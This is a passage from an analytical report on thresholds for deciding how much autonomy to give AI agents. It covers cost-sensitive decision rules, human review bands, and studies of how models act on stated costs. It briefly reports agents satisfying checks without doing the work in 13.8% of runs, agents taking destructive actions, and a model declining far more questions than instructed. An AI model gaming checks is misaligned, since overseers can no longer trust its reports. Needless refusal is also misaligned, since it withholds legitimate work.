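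That trade-off assumes a fixed amount of work, but agents also produce more work to check. In *Beyond Code Generation*, Bhati (2026) calls the resulting review, testing and rework a "verification tax". Bhati cites research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang on more than 100,000 software developers, in which autonomous coding agents raised the number of saved code changes by 180% but software releases by only 30%. Review probably explains only part of that gap, and 30% more releases is still a gain. But reviewers have limits, and according to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), an organisation has to establish before delegating how many agents one expert can oversee without tiring or missing too much.

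### The case that too little is worse

The most general argument for giving a system more freedom comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), W. Ross Ashby proved the law of requisite variety. Suppose a controller faces *r* kinds of disturbance and has *c* possible responses, and each response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. Whatever the controller does, there will be at least *r*/*c* different outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, each response can produce it for at most one disturbance, so a script with three remedies that faces twelve kinds of fault leaves at least nine unrepaired. Only a greater variety of responses can lower that minimum, and an agent that works out its next step as it goes has far more responses than a script.

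The proof assumes that no response works for two different disturbances. In practice, restarting a server or restoring yesterday's file fixes many different faults, so a short script can handle many of them. A script that hands unfamiliar faults to an engineer can also draw on all the engineer's responses. Ashby's law sets only a minimum number of responses. A controller with enough responses may still choose the wrong one, and a larger repertoire includes more ways to make things worse.

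The law also supports adaptivity more than authority. The Cloudflare search needed many different possible next steps, but the remedy was a single action that an engineer could take.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) responds to a test of laboratory safety whose designers judged current models unsafe because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour replies that researchers miss hazards too, especially when tired or absorbed in their work, and that an imperfect second checker still catches some of what they miss. Radpour concludes that the worst failures in such settings are "silent omissions", because an overlooked build-up of static electricity can cause an explosion, whereas needless warnings cause friction.

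This argument is about missed hazards in general, not autonomy, since the AI only gives advice and the choice is whether to have a second checker at all. But Radpour's illustrative figures can be applied to autonomy by adding the case in which the AI replaces the researcher. Radpour supposes that an alert researcher catches 80% of hazards, a tired one 50% and the AI 70%, then multiplies the researcher's chance of missing a hazard by the AI's, which assumes that their misses are independent.

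| Who checks | Hazards missed, alert researcher | Hazards missed, tired researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher alone | 20% | 50% |
| Researcher and AI | 6% | 15% |
| AI alone | 30% | 30% |

With an alert researcher, leaving out the AI adds 14 percentage points to the share of hazards missed and leaving out the researcher adds 24, so too much autonomy is the worse mistake. With a tired researcher, the increases are 35 and 15 points, so too little autonomy is worse. Missed hazards matter more than false alarms, but that doesn't determine which mistake is worse, because either can cause hazards to be missed. Radpour also warns that a second checker helps less when people defer uncritically to the AI, since the person and the AI then miss the same things.

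### The case that too much is worse

Mitchell and colleagues describe a dangerous false alarm from 1980, when computer systems wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems. A false alarm does little harm as long as somebody checks it before acting. But if the system that raises the alarm also has the authority to respond, its mistake can do as much damage as a missed attack.

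They argue that risks to people grow as users give up control. They assessed how more autonomy would affect 14 values. For nine, including privacy, safety and security, they judged that risks rise with autonomy. For the other five, including efficiency and helpfulness to the user, they found that more autonomy brings both benefits and risks. They based these judgements on published research and on how companies describe their products, not on counts of harm. They also didn't estimate the harm from giving AI less autonomy, such as a longer outage or an unread contract.

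Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion is narrower than their argument. They reject only "fully autonomous" agents, which write and run their own code beyond predefined limits, and prefer semi-autonomous systems. On their scale, an agent that chooses which of its developers' tools to use, and when, is still semi-autonomous, so their objection doesn't cover many of the agents that a recommender might propose. A ban on self-written code could also make agents less accurate. Metzger's agent avoided copying errors by writing code, and it did so inside a sandbox, a closed-off workspace, which is the kind of limit that Mitchell and colleagues want to keep.

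Keeping a person formally in control may achieve less than it seems to. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) cites Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. An AI that draws up the list of options can gain real authority even if a manager signs off on the result. Some of the dangers of too much autonomy can therefore arise even when the AI is only an assistant.

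Economics also gives a reason to be cautious about irreversible acts. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered whether to develop wild land when the benefits are uncertain. An owner can't undo development, but one who waits can learn more and still develop later. They showed that waiting therefore has a value, even to someone who doesn't mind risk, that a simple comparison of average benefits leaves out.

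Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent suspects a copy of a database is corrupt and could end an outage by deleting it. There is a 70% chance that it is right, which would save 10 hours of work, and a 30% chance that it would destroy good data, at a cost of 20 hours. Deleting at once is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 hour

on average, which is better than never deleting. But suppose a check could settle the question, at a cost of one hour's delay. The agent would then delete the copy only if it was corrupt, which is worth

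0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 hours.

Waiting is worth five hours more than acting at once, but it loses that advantage if the loss from delay exceeds six hours. Delay can also cause irreversible harm. If an intruder is copying patient records while an agent waits for permission to disconnect a machine, nobody can get those records back. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning favours whichever choice keeps more options open, which is usually waiting. It gives no reason to stop the agent from investigating in the meantime.

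*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker deciding whether to hand a task to an AI. A worker who overrates the AI delegates too much, and the quality of the work falls in more situations. A worker who underrates it does more by hand, which reduces both the gains and the losses from using AI. Too little delegation is the milder error in this model largely because the worker can do the task. If nobody can do it by hand, or not in time, this reason no longer holds. The worker in the model also misjudges the AI's ability, not how much the task will change.

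How often each mistake occurs matters as well as how much damage it does, and *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) gives a reason to expect too much delegation. A worker who delegates saves some effort, worth *e*, while the organisation bears the AI's errors. If delegating is worth *U* to the organisation, it wants the worker to delegate only when *U* is at least 0, but the worker will do so whenever *U* is at least −*e*. If delegating saves the worker $10 of effort, for example, the worker will hand over even a job on which the AI loses the organisation $6. This result assumes that only the worker benefits from the saved effort, but an organisation that pays for the worker's time would also gain something from saving it.

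Incentives like these affect people who choose for themselves. A program that makes recommendations by scoring written descriptions has no effort to save, and may well err in the opposite direction, as STRIDE did the few times it was wrong. So which mistake is more common may depend on whether a person or a program makes the choice.

### Fixed workflows and agents on the same tasks

Three 2026 studies test the common advice to start with fixed workflows, or something close to it, by running systems with different amounts of freedom on the same tasks.

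| Task | Systems compared | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 mixed tasks | Fixed workflow / agent | 64% / 56% | $0.70 / $1.66 per 100 examples |
| Downloading medical reports | Fixed script / agent | 98.9% / 96.5% | $0.030 / $0.187 per report |
| Matching texts to translations | Single call / agent | 93.4% / 93.9% | $1.16 / $2.03 for 452 texts |

The 19 tasks come from *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026). They include tax rules, medical calculations and trip planning. For each task, the team wrote a fixed workflow, then gave the same tools to an agent that chose its own steps. Both used DeepSeek-V3.1, an older model. A single call without tools was cheapest, at $0.44 per 100 examples, but averaged only 47%.

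Their results for individual tasks allow a nearly direct comparison of the two mistakes. The workflow did better on 12 tasks, by about 15 percentage points on average, and the agent did better on the other 7, by about 5 points. Choosing the agent for a task that suited the workflow therefore lost about three times as much accuracy as choosing the workflow for a task that suited the agent. The agent also cost more on every task.

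The comparison is somewhat unfair to agents. The team tuned the workflows by hand over about six weeks, while the agents ran on a default prompt, and the cost figures leave out that labour. Most of the tasks also supply all the information at the start, so little new can come up during the work. One exception is a retail test with simulated customers. The agent scored 56% and cost $7.03 per 100 examples, while the workflow scored 52% and cost $4.75. That fits the view that changeable tasks favour agents, but the lead is small and comes from only one task. On another interactive test, which uses simulated patient records, the workflow led by 87% to 69%.

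Schulz and colleagues compared their download program with an agent on the records of 69 patients, and repeated the test a week later. Both tools used the same rules for which reports to collect. The program took 16 seconds per patient and the agent took 207. Over the two rounds, the program collected all 142 reports, plus five wrong documents. The agent collected 11 wrong documents and missed five reports, all in the first round. (Schulz and colleagues also write that both tools collected every expected report for every registered patient, which can't be true of the agent's first round.) So only the agent missed reports, although the website's layout hadn't changed between the rounds.

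The study kept the layout the same, so it didn't test changing layouts, where an agent should have the advantage. Its cost figures still help estimate how often the layout would have to change to justify using one. The agent cost about 16 cents more per report than the program. If a new layout broke the program and a developer needed an hour to repair it, at an assumed $50, the repair would cost as much as the agent's extra cost over about 320 reports, or between four and five rounds of this study. If the layout changed more often than that, the agent would be cheaper, provided it handled new layouts without help and its errors added no cost.

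*Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) sets out the same trade-off for workflows that a program derives from recordings of an agent at work. The agent's total cost starts at zero and rises with each run. The workflow starts with a fixed cost *F*, for the recordings and the conversion, and then costs very little per run. If a run costs *a* with the agent and *w* with the workflow, the workflow becomes cheaper after

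*n* = *F* / (*a* − *w*)

runs. An organisation can therefore begin with an agent and switch to a workflow once a task has proved repetitive. Choosing too much autonomy at first then costs only the price of the early runs, so long as the agent does no damage during them. But this works only for jobs that take much the same course each time.

Metzger's results, in the table's last row, show that too little autonomy can seem harmless on one kind of input but reduce accuracy on another. On short texts prepared for the test, a single call and an agent were almost equally accurate. On ten complete discourses as their publisher presents them online, with notes and headings, the single call's accuracy fell to 71.5% and the agent's to 84.3%. The three longest discourses accounted for the gap. When Metzger cut the same documents into chunks of about 850 words, the single call scored 93.4% and the agent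 93.5%.

A recommender that saw the results on whole documents might conclude that the task needs an agent, when splitting the documents into smaller pieces would have worked just as well. But Metzger used the correct answers to decide where to split them. Someone with a new document would have to find the right places to split it without those answers, and it isn't clear how much of the accuracy would remain.

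Extra autonomy can also bring a small gain while using much more computation. *WorkflowOps* (2026) compared a fixed pool of agents with a system that created new ones when it judged the pool insufficient. Creating new agents raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, or about five problems in a test of 300, but used 1.9 times as many model calls and 2.7 times as much text.

These experiments mostly measure wrong answers and computing costs. Overall, their results favour the less autonomous option on stable tasks. But the general arguments rely on losses from outages that grow longer and actions that can't be reversed, and none of the experiments measures these.

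### What decides which mistake is worse

When a script gets stuck, the loss is roughly *h* × *t*, where *h* is the harm in dollars per hour and *t* is the number of hours before somebody capable takes over. A wrong action by an agent does some lasting damage *D* however quickly anyone responds. Suppose an outage costs $2,000 an hour and *D* is $5,000. If the script stops with an error message and an engineer takes over in 15 minutes, too little autonomy costs $500, a tenth as much as the agent's mistake. If the script reports success and nobody looks for ten hours, too little autonomy costs $20,000, four times as much as the agent's mistake.

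On many tasks *h* is close to zero. Almost nothing is lost if a batch of old scan reports waits until morning, so a tool that stops to ask for help does little harm. The case for more autonomy is much stronger when a service is down or an attacker is still active.

A short *t* requires a person to fall back on who can do the work. Rytilahti and colleagues point out that people without technical training can often judge only an AI system's finished product, not the steps that led to it. Handing such a person a half-finished investigation may achieve nothing. An agent isn't necessarily better, because the same person can't supervise one either. Rytilahti and colleagues would limit these users to well-defined, restricted problems, which avoids some of the damage from both mistakes but leaves the harder work undone.

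*D* depends on whether anyone can undo the agent's actions. If an engineer can reverse whatever the agent does, even a fairly unreliable agent may be worth trying while the outage is expensive. Arrow and Fisher's case for waiting is strongest for payments, deletions and disclosures, which are harder to reverse. Reversibility affects how much authority to recommend, but hardly affects how much adaptivity to recommend. An agent that can only read non-confidential logs has almost no way to do lasting damage, so recommending it needlessly mainly wastes computing and the time people spend on its reports.

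The harm from either mistake can keep growing until somebody notices it. An agent that wrongly blocks customers does more damage every hour, as does a script that misses a fault. Rytilahti and colleagues suggest that, before choosing an agent, people consider how easily someone can verify the output. Agents can make this harder, since some learn to satisfy a check without doing the work. Bhati cites a test of long software projects in which agents did so in 13.8% of runs. Scripts with the same low level of autonomy also vary widely in how quickly someone notices their failures. One that halts with an error message brings an engineer within minutes, whereas one that prints an all-clear may go unquestioned until customers complain.

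## Turning the costs into a threshold

Once a recommender has estimated how bad each mistake is, it can calculate how likely a task must be to need an agent before recommending one is worthwhile. This probability is its *threshold*, and it can be far from 50%.

### Two options

Suppose the choice is between an agent and a fixed script. Let *p* be the probability that the task is dynamic enough to need an agent. Let *C*ᵤ be the cost of giving a script a task that needs an agent, and *C*ₒ the cost of giving an agent a task that a script could have done. The script then costs *p*·*C*ᵤ on average and the agent costs (1 − *p*)·*C*ₒ. The agent is cheaper when

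(1 − *p*)·*C*ₒ < *p*·*C*ᵤ,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*ₒ / (*C*ₒ + *C*ᵤ).

Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) derives the general form of this rule for programs that sort cases into two classes. If an under-recommendation costs 40 and an over-recommendation costs 10, the threshold is 10/50, or 0.2, so the recommender should propose an agent even when a script would probably do. If the costs are swapped, the threshold is 0.8. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs, so saying that too little autonomy does more damage when it happens is equivalent to saying that the threshold is below 0.5.

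In the outage example, downtime costs $2,000 an hour and a wrong action by an agent does $5,000 of damage. If an engineer takes over from a stuck script within 15 minutes, too little autonomy costs $500 and the threshold is 5,000/5,500, or 0.91. If nobody notices for ten hours, it costs $20,000 and the threshold is 0.2. Both thresholds assume that an agent that wasn't needed always takes the wrong action. If it takes the wrong action one time in ten, its average cost is $500, and the thresholds fall to 0.5 and about 0.02.

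Elkan's version also includes the cost of a right choice, since an agent may do some damage even on a task that needs one. If that damage averages 15, the advantage of using an agent on such a task shrinks from 40 to 25, and the threshold rises from 0.2 to 10/35, or 0.29. If it averages 40 or more, the task needs more autonomy than it can safely be given, and no probability justifies an agent.

An organisation has to measure all these costs from the same starting point, and Elkan warns that it is easy to get this wrong with missed gains. Suppose an agent would save 40 by ending an outage early. The organisation can enter that as a loss of 40 for the script or as a gain of 40 for the agent. If it enters both, it counts the same 40 twice, so the difference between the script and the agent becomes 80 and the threshold falls to 0.11.

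The rule also needs both costs. Asthana and colleagues measured only one, so we can't derive a threshold from their results. Language models often miss such gaps. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six small models a set of decisions, half of which had irrelevant details in place of one or both costs. Answering directly, the models identified which costs were missing, if any, in 11% to 43% of cases. Training on similar problems raised this to between 85% and 99.7%.

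### Three levels

With three levels of autonomy, the recommender needs a cost for each combination of what it recommends and what the task turns out to need. The costs here are invented:

| Recommendation | A call suffices | The task needs an assistant | The task needs an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | 0 | 8 | 60 |
| Assistant | 2 | 0 | 40 |
| Agent | 12 | 10 | 0 |

Suppose the probabilities of the three needs are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The expected costs are

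model call: 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 60 = 22

assistant: 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 40 = 12.4

agent: 0.2 × 12 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.4

The recommender should propose an agent, although the task most likely needs only an assistant. STRIDE's classifier, which returns the most likely level, would propose an assistant, and the average cost would be 5 higher. Elkan gives a similar example from banking, where it can make sense to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

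In this table, an agent costs 10 more than an assistant when the task doesn't need an agent and 40 less when it does, so the agent is the better choice of the two if the probability that the task needs one exceeds 20%. A model call has the lowest expected cost only if the recommender is more than 80% sure that a call suffices and the probability that the task needs an agent is no more than about 9%.

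Most tables don't give such tidy boundaries. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, uses one to decide whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. The instruction may be clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, and carrying out an unsafe one costs 20. With Derner's costs, the robot should go ahead only if the probability that the instruction is clear exceeds

5 × *p*(ambiguous) + 2 × *p*(impossible) + 18 × *p*(unsafe).

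A 4% chance that an instruction is unsafe therefore counts for more than a 10% chance that it is ambiguous.

A single dynamism score doesn't supply the probabilities these rules require. STRIDE's score of 0.35 for summarising a meeting doesn't mean that 35% of such tasks need an agent. An organisation could estimate the probability by collecting past tasks with similar scores and calculating what share needed an agent. Elkan similarly recommends that, when a classifier ranks cases correctly but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1, its users find by trial which score corresponds to the desired probability and use that score as the cut-off.

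### When both candidates make mistakes

So far, each level of autonomy either suits a task or doesn't. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used expected values for a comparison in which both candidates can fail. They wanted to know whether a person or an automatic system should be responsible for detecting failures. Their criterion requires each candidate's rates of misses and false alarms, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the probability of a failure. Leaving out the benefits, each candidate's expected cost is

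*P*·*m*·*C*ₘ + (1 − *P*)·*f*·*C*𝒻

where *P* is the probability of a failure, *m* the candidate's miss rate, *f* its false-alarm rate, and *C*ₘ and *C*𝒻 the costs of a miss and a false alarm.

In an invented example, a person misses 20% of failures and raises a false alarm in 2% of normal cases, while an automatic system misses 5% and raises a false alarm in 10%. A miss does 100 units of harm and a false alarm does 10. The automatic system then does less harm on average only if failures occur in more than about 5% of cases. Below that rate, its extra false alarms do more harm than it prevents by catching more failures.

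An organisation could compare a script with an agent in the same way. It would need to run both on a sample of tasks and count their errors. This is more work than judging what each task needs, but it would also show how often the agent fails on tasks that suit an agent.

### What a biased estimate does

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that a constant bias in the estimated probability has the same effect as moving the threshold. Suppose a recommender always underestimates the probability that a task needs an agent by 0.1. A task with a true probability of 0.25 then gets an estimate of 0.15, below the threshold of 0.2. The recommender proposes an agent only if the true probability exceeds 0.3, just as an unbiased recommender with a threshold of 0.3 would.

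With costs of 40 and 10, a script costs 50 × (*p* − 0.2) more than an agent on average, so the bias adds 2.5 for the task at 0.25. The extra cost is small because the two options cost almost the same near the threshold. For the same reason, the direction of the bias hardly matters there. If tasks are spread evenly over all probabilities from 0 to 1, a bias of 0.1 in either direction adds an average of 0.25 per task, even though one mistake costs four times as much as the other.

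Large biases are different because their direction matters. On the same even spread of tasks, a recommender whose estimates are so low that it never proposes an agent costs 16 more per task than the best rule. One that always proposes an agent costs only 1 more. So when too little autonomy is the costlier mistake, a severe underestimate is much worse than a severe overestimate, but a slight underestimate need not be worse than a slight overestimate. An uneven spread of tasks can change this. If many tasks have probabilities just above 0.2 and few just below, a slight underestimate is also worse.

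A change in the mix of tasks can also bias the estimates. Suppose a recommender was trained on tasks of which a third needed an agent, as in STRIDE's test, and is now used in a department where only a tenth do. Elkan gives a correction for such shifts, which assumes that nothing else about the tasks has changed. The odds that a typical task needs an agent have fallen from 1/2 to 1/9, so the correction multiplies the odds for each task by 2/9. An estimate of 0.3, or odds of 3/7, becomes a probability of about 0.09. With a threshold of 0.2, the recommender would propose an agent for this task before the correction but not after it.

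### Counting the same asymmetry twice

If a recommender's estimates are 0.1 too low, its designers can either add 0.1 to every estimate or lower the cut-off from 0.2 to 0.1. Either change alone restores the right recommendations. If they make both, the recommender proposes an agent whenever the true probability exceeds 0.1, as though too little autonomy were nine times as bad as too much, rather than four times.

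A team can also count the costs twice. If it worries about missing dynamic tasks, it may inflate its estimates to be safe. Elkan discusses a common way to do this, which is to change the proportions of the examples a program learns from. If the team keeps only a quarter of the stable tasks, the dynamic ones count four times as much, and a threshold of 0.5 on the new estimates is equivalent to 0.2 on the old ones. But if the team then applies the 0.2 threshold to the new estimates, the equivalent threshold on the old ones falls to about 0.06, as if the cost ratio were 16 to 1.

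Elkan advises estimating the probabilities from the unaltered examples and applying the costs only afterwards. Derner's system also keeps the probabilities and costs separate, so its operator can change the costs without refitting anything.

A language model can let the costs of mistakes influence its probability estimates without anybody intending it. Yamin and colleagues asked their models for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out, and later gave them the same evidence along with the costs of each mistake. The costs don't affect whether the student drops out, but when the models answered directly, their probabilities shifted by roughly 0.16 to 0.24 beyond normal random variation. They report the size of the shifts but not their direction, so the shifts may not all be cases of counting the costs twice. It is still safer to ask a model how likely a task is to need an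 agent before telling it the costs of a mistake.

### Do models apply a threshold themselves?

An organisation could skip the calculation and leave the decision to the model. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how well this works when a model has to choose between acting on its own prediction and passing the decision to a human. Passing it on costs human labour, *c*ₗ, and acting on a wrong prediction costs *c*𝓌. If *p* is the probability that the model's prediction is right, acting costs (1 − *p*)·*c*𝓌 on average, so the model should act only if

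*p* > 1 − *c*ₗ/*c*𝓌.

If an error costs four times as much as the labour, the threshold is 75%. This threshold applies to the probability that the model is right, not the probability that the task is dynamic. Here too, a high threshold means less autonomy because acting wrongly is expensive.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models, all older than today's best, records of real human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, offensive comments and films. Each model predicted the decision and then chose whether to act. It also received a hint about how reliable a simple prediction would be, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. By varying the hint, they estimated the accuracy at which each model would act half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

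The thresholds ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A value over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would hand off more than half of its decisions even if it were always right. A threshold of 53% makes sense if an error costs about twice as much as human labour, and GPT-5-nano's threshold of 91% makes sense if an error costs about eleven times as much. Nobody had told the models either cost. Model size didn't predict the threshold, and two models from the same company could differ by 38 percentage points.

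DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hints and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it passed on decisions, rather than from its stated confidence. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, or 66%. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, with an inferred estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But its estimate was as much as 38 points too low on some loan cases and as much as 27 points too high on some comments, so adding or subtracting one fixed amount would not correct the bias.

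They also tried to bring two of the models closer to the 75% threshold. The table shows how often each made the cheaper choice:

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely improved Qwen's decisions unless it also reasoned at length. Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, worked better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen to read the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost and compare it with the cost of asking. It then chose correctly almost every time, even on film choices, which the training had left out. But the training had not taught it to estimate the accuracy itself. Without the hint, it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated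 from that, so at the four-to-one cost ratio it chose correctly in only 48% to 68% of cases.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and action in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*. The models they tested could answer exam questions or decline them. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points and declining earned nothing, so a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ). When the team raised λ from 0.1 to 100, which moves that threshold from 9% to 99%, the models still answered nearly every question.

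Wang, Zhou and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On the hardest exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved all ten models' scores. But every score was still negative, so the models would have done better by declining every question. The rule worked as it should, but the models' stated confidence was much too high.

Other models have made the opposite mistake. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when instructed to use a threshold of only 10%.

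Newer models seem to follow stated costs better. Derner tested two methods on three small models from late 2026, each with and without a reasoning step. The first method put the whole cost table in the prompt and asked for the lowest-cost action. The second estimated the probabilities from eleven answers and applied the table outside the model. On household instructions like those Derner had used to fit the system, the second method had significantly lower costs in all six set-ups, averaging 0.28 per instruction against 0.57 for the first. On two unfamiliar kinds of robot, its costs were significantly lower in only two of the six, both without the reasoning step. Since the second method needs eleven answers instead of one, stating the costs in the prompt may be good enough for a model that reasons, though an organisation would have to test this on its own tasks.

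### Different thresholds for different tasks and actions

Costs vary from case to case, and the threshold should vary with them. In another of Elkan's examples, a bank loses $20 in goodwill if it refuses a legitimate card payment and gains $20 if it refuses a fraudulent one. If it approves a payment, it earns 2% of the amount when the payment is legitimate and loses the full amount when it is fraudulent. The bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above 15%, and a $5,000 payment if it is above 2.3%.

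The threshold also depends on circumstances. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft program from the 1990s that read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. The threshold for opening a calendar window rose when the user was concentrating on something else, because an unwanted window was then more of a nuisance, and fell when the user was in a hurry, because a missing one was then worse. Users could enter their own values for each outcome or simply set the thresholds. Horvitz points out that a threshold set by hand still implies a view about how bad each mistake is. A manager who wants to be 90% sure before using an agent is treating too much autonomy as nine times as bad as too little, and may not agree with that ratio once they see it written down.

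A more general result also supports setting thresholds by type of task. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove that it is rational for a person to be willing to delegate every kind of decision to an agent only if its values match theirs almost perfectly and they trust its beliefs. For a particular kind of task, delegating can be worthwhile even if the agent's goals differ somewhat, provided it is accurate enough or can do things the person can't. The proof assumes that the person and the agent are both perfectly rational, which people and language models are not.

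Actions within one task can also need different thresholds. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes "delegation envelopes", which are sets of actions that an organisation authorises in advance. Before acting, the agent must be confident enough that it has understood the task, relied on permitted evidence and followed an allowed procedure, and that it has the authority to act. The required confidence should rise with the severity of the action, or at least never fall. For example, an agent might be allowed to isolate a compromised computer on its own but not delete the data on it, or to reserve a plane ticket but not buy it.

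Armesto and Kolb offer this as a conceptual framework, without testing it, and don't say how fast the required confidence should rise. The cost rule gives one answer. Suppose failing to take a justified action costs $1,000. If taking it wrongly costs $250, the agent needs to be 20% sure. The required confidence rises to 50% if a wrong action costs $1,000, 90% at $9,000 and 99% at $99,000.

This applies to the severity of the action, not of the situation. A worse outage makes waiting more harmful. If a wrong repair would be no more harmful than before, the threshold for a repair should fall. If both harms double, the threshold should stay the same. Requiring more certainty in every serious incident would slow down harmless steps, such as reading logs, when delay does the most harm.

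Thresholds for single actions also don't guarantee that a whole plan is safe. If an agent takes ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%. Armesto and Kolb therefore add limits on sequences of actions. For example, an organisation might let an employee draft a payment or approve one, but not do both for the same payment.

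### When the costs are uncertain

Organisations rarely know either cost exactly. If too much autonomy costs 10 and too little costs between 20 and 90, the threshold lies between 10/100 and 10/30, or 0.10 and 0.33. A task with a probability of 0.5 should get an agent and one with a probability of 0.05 should not, wherever in that range the true cost lies. Better cost estimates could change the decision only for tasks with probabilities between 0.10 and 0.33.

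For those, the right figure is the average cost, provided the size of the cost is unrelated to how likely the task is to need an agent. If 20 and 90 are equally likely, the average is 55 and the threshold is 10/65, or 0.15. Averaging the two thresholds instead would give 0.22, which is too high.

The range can also help in choosing between recommenders. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proposes scoring predictions only over thresholds plausible in practice, because the usual measures also give weight to cost ratios that no expert would accept. Here that would mean comparing recommenders on thresholds from 0.10 to 0.33. The comparison also requires an assumption about how the costs change across the range. According to *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025), one common method, the Brier curve, keeps the sum of the two costs fixed,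 so one falls as the other rises. That doesn't fit this case, where one cost is known and the other is uncertain.

An organisation that can't estimate how bad a mistake is can still limit how often it happens. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) does this for agents that can ask for support. It caps how often an agent goes without support that would have helped, and the agent asks as rarely as the cap allows. A recommender could similarly cap the share of tasks needing an agent that it gives to something weaker, then recommend agents as rarely as that cap allows. But Horvitz's point about hidden costs also applies to a cap, because a stricter cap lowers the threshold for recommending an agent.

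Choosing the option with the least bad worst case is a poor alternative because it ignores probabilities. In the three-level table, the worst outcomes are 60 for a call, 40 for an assistant and 12 for an agent, so the recommender would propose an agent even for looking up an exchange rate.

Rare, extreme costs are a bigger problem than wide ranges. In one of Derner's comparison systems, the model classified each instruction ten times, and the system turned the votes into probabilities. For one model, even ten "clear" votes left a probability of about 4% for each of the other three conditions. Because carrying out an unsafe instruction has a cost of 20, that 4% made the robot ask every time. On the two unfamiliar kinds of robot, all 42 of the model's unanimous "clear" verdicts were right, so none of those questions was needed. The 4% came from the model's record on the household instructions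 Derner used to fit the system, where its unanimous verdicts were less reliable. On similar household instructions kept back for testing, 38 of its 199 unanimous "clear" verdicts were wrong.

Derner's main system combined the votes with graded ratings of ambiguity, feasibility and risk, and it was much less sensitive to extreme costs than the system that used only votes. When Derner varied the cost of carrying out an unsafe instruction from 5 to 100, the main system's average cost per instruction on the unfamiliar robots stayed between 0.05 and 0.09, while the votes-only system's rose from 0.06 to 0.22. Rerunning old decisions with several cost tables, as Derner did, is an easy way to find out whether the exact figures matter.

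It can't determine how often a disaster will happen, though. With the earlier costs of 40 and 10, suppose that an agent occasionally deletes a database, at a cost of 50,000, whether or not the task needed an agent. If this happens once in 10,000 runs, it adds 5 to the average cost of using an agent and raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.3. If it happens more than once in 1,250 runs, it adds more than 40, and an agent is never worth using. An organisation would need about 3,700 runs without an accident to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,250, and few will have that many for one kind of task. Until then, the threshold depends mainly on a guess about the rate. Taking away the agent's permission to delete databases removes the need to guess and returns the threshold to 0.2, as long as the agent can do the work without that permission.

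## Where a human should check, and when checking fails

A recommender that can't tell whether a task needs an agent can ask a person instead of guessing. This is called *escalation*, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much time and effort asking takes and how often the person is right.

### The review band

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) works out the best rule for when a pattern-recognition program should decline to classify a case. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states the rule in terms of losses: the program should decline whenever its best guess has a higher expected loss than declining, which for a recommender means asking a reviewer.

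As before, using a script for a task that needs an agent costs 40, and using an agent for a task that doesn't need one costs 10. If a task needs an agent with probability *p*, the average cost is 40*p* with a script and 10(1 − *p*) with an agent. If a review costs 4 and the reviewer is always right, asking costs 4 whatever the task needs. Asking costs less than a script when 40*p* > 4, or *p* > 0.10, and less than an agent when 10(1 − *p*) > 4, or *p* < 0.60. The range from 0.10 to 0.60 is the *review band*. Most of it lies above the old threshold of 0.2, so most reviews concern tasks that would otherwise have gone to an agent.

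Real reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer is wrong with probability *e*, whatever the task needs, asking costs

4 + *e* × [40*p* + 10(1 − *p*)].

With *e* = 0.2, this comes to 6 + 6*p*. Asking now beats a script only when 40*p* > 6 + 6*p*, or *p* > 0.18, and beats an agent only when 10(1 − *p*) > 6 + 6*p*, or *p* < 0.25.

| Reviewer is wrong | Cost of asking | Review band | Saving at *p* = 0.2 |
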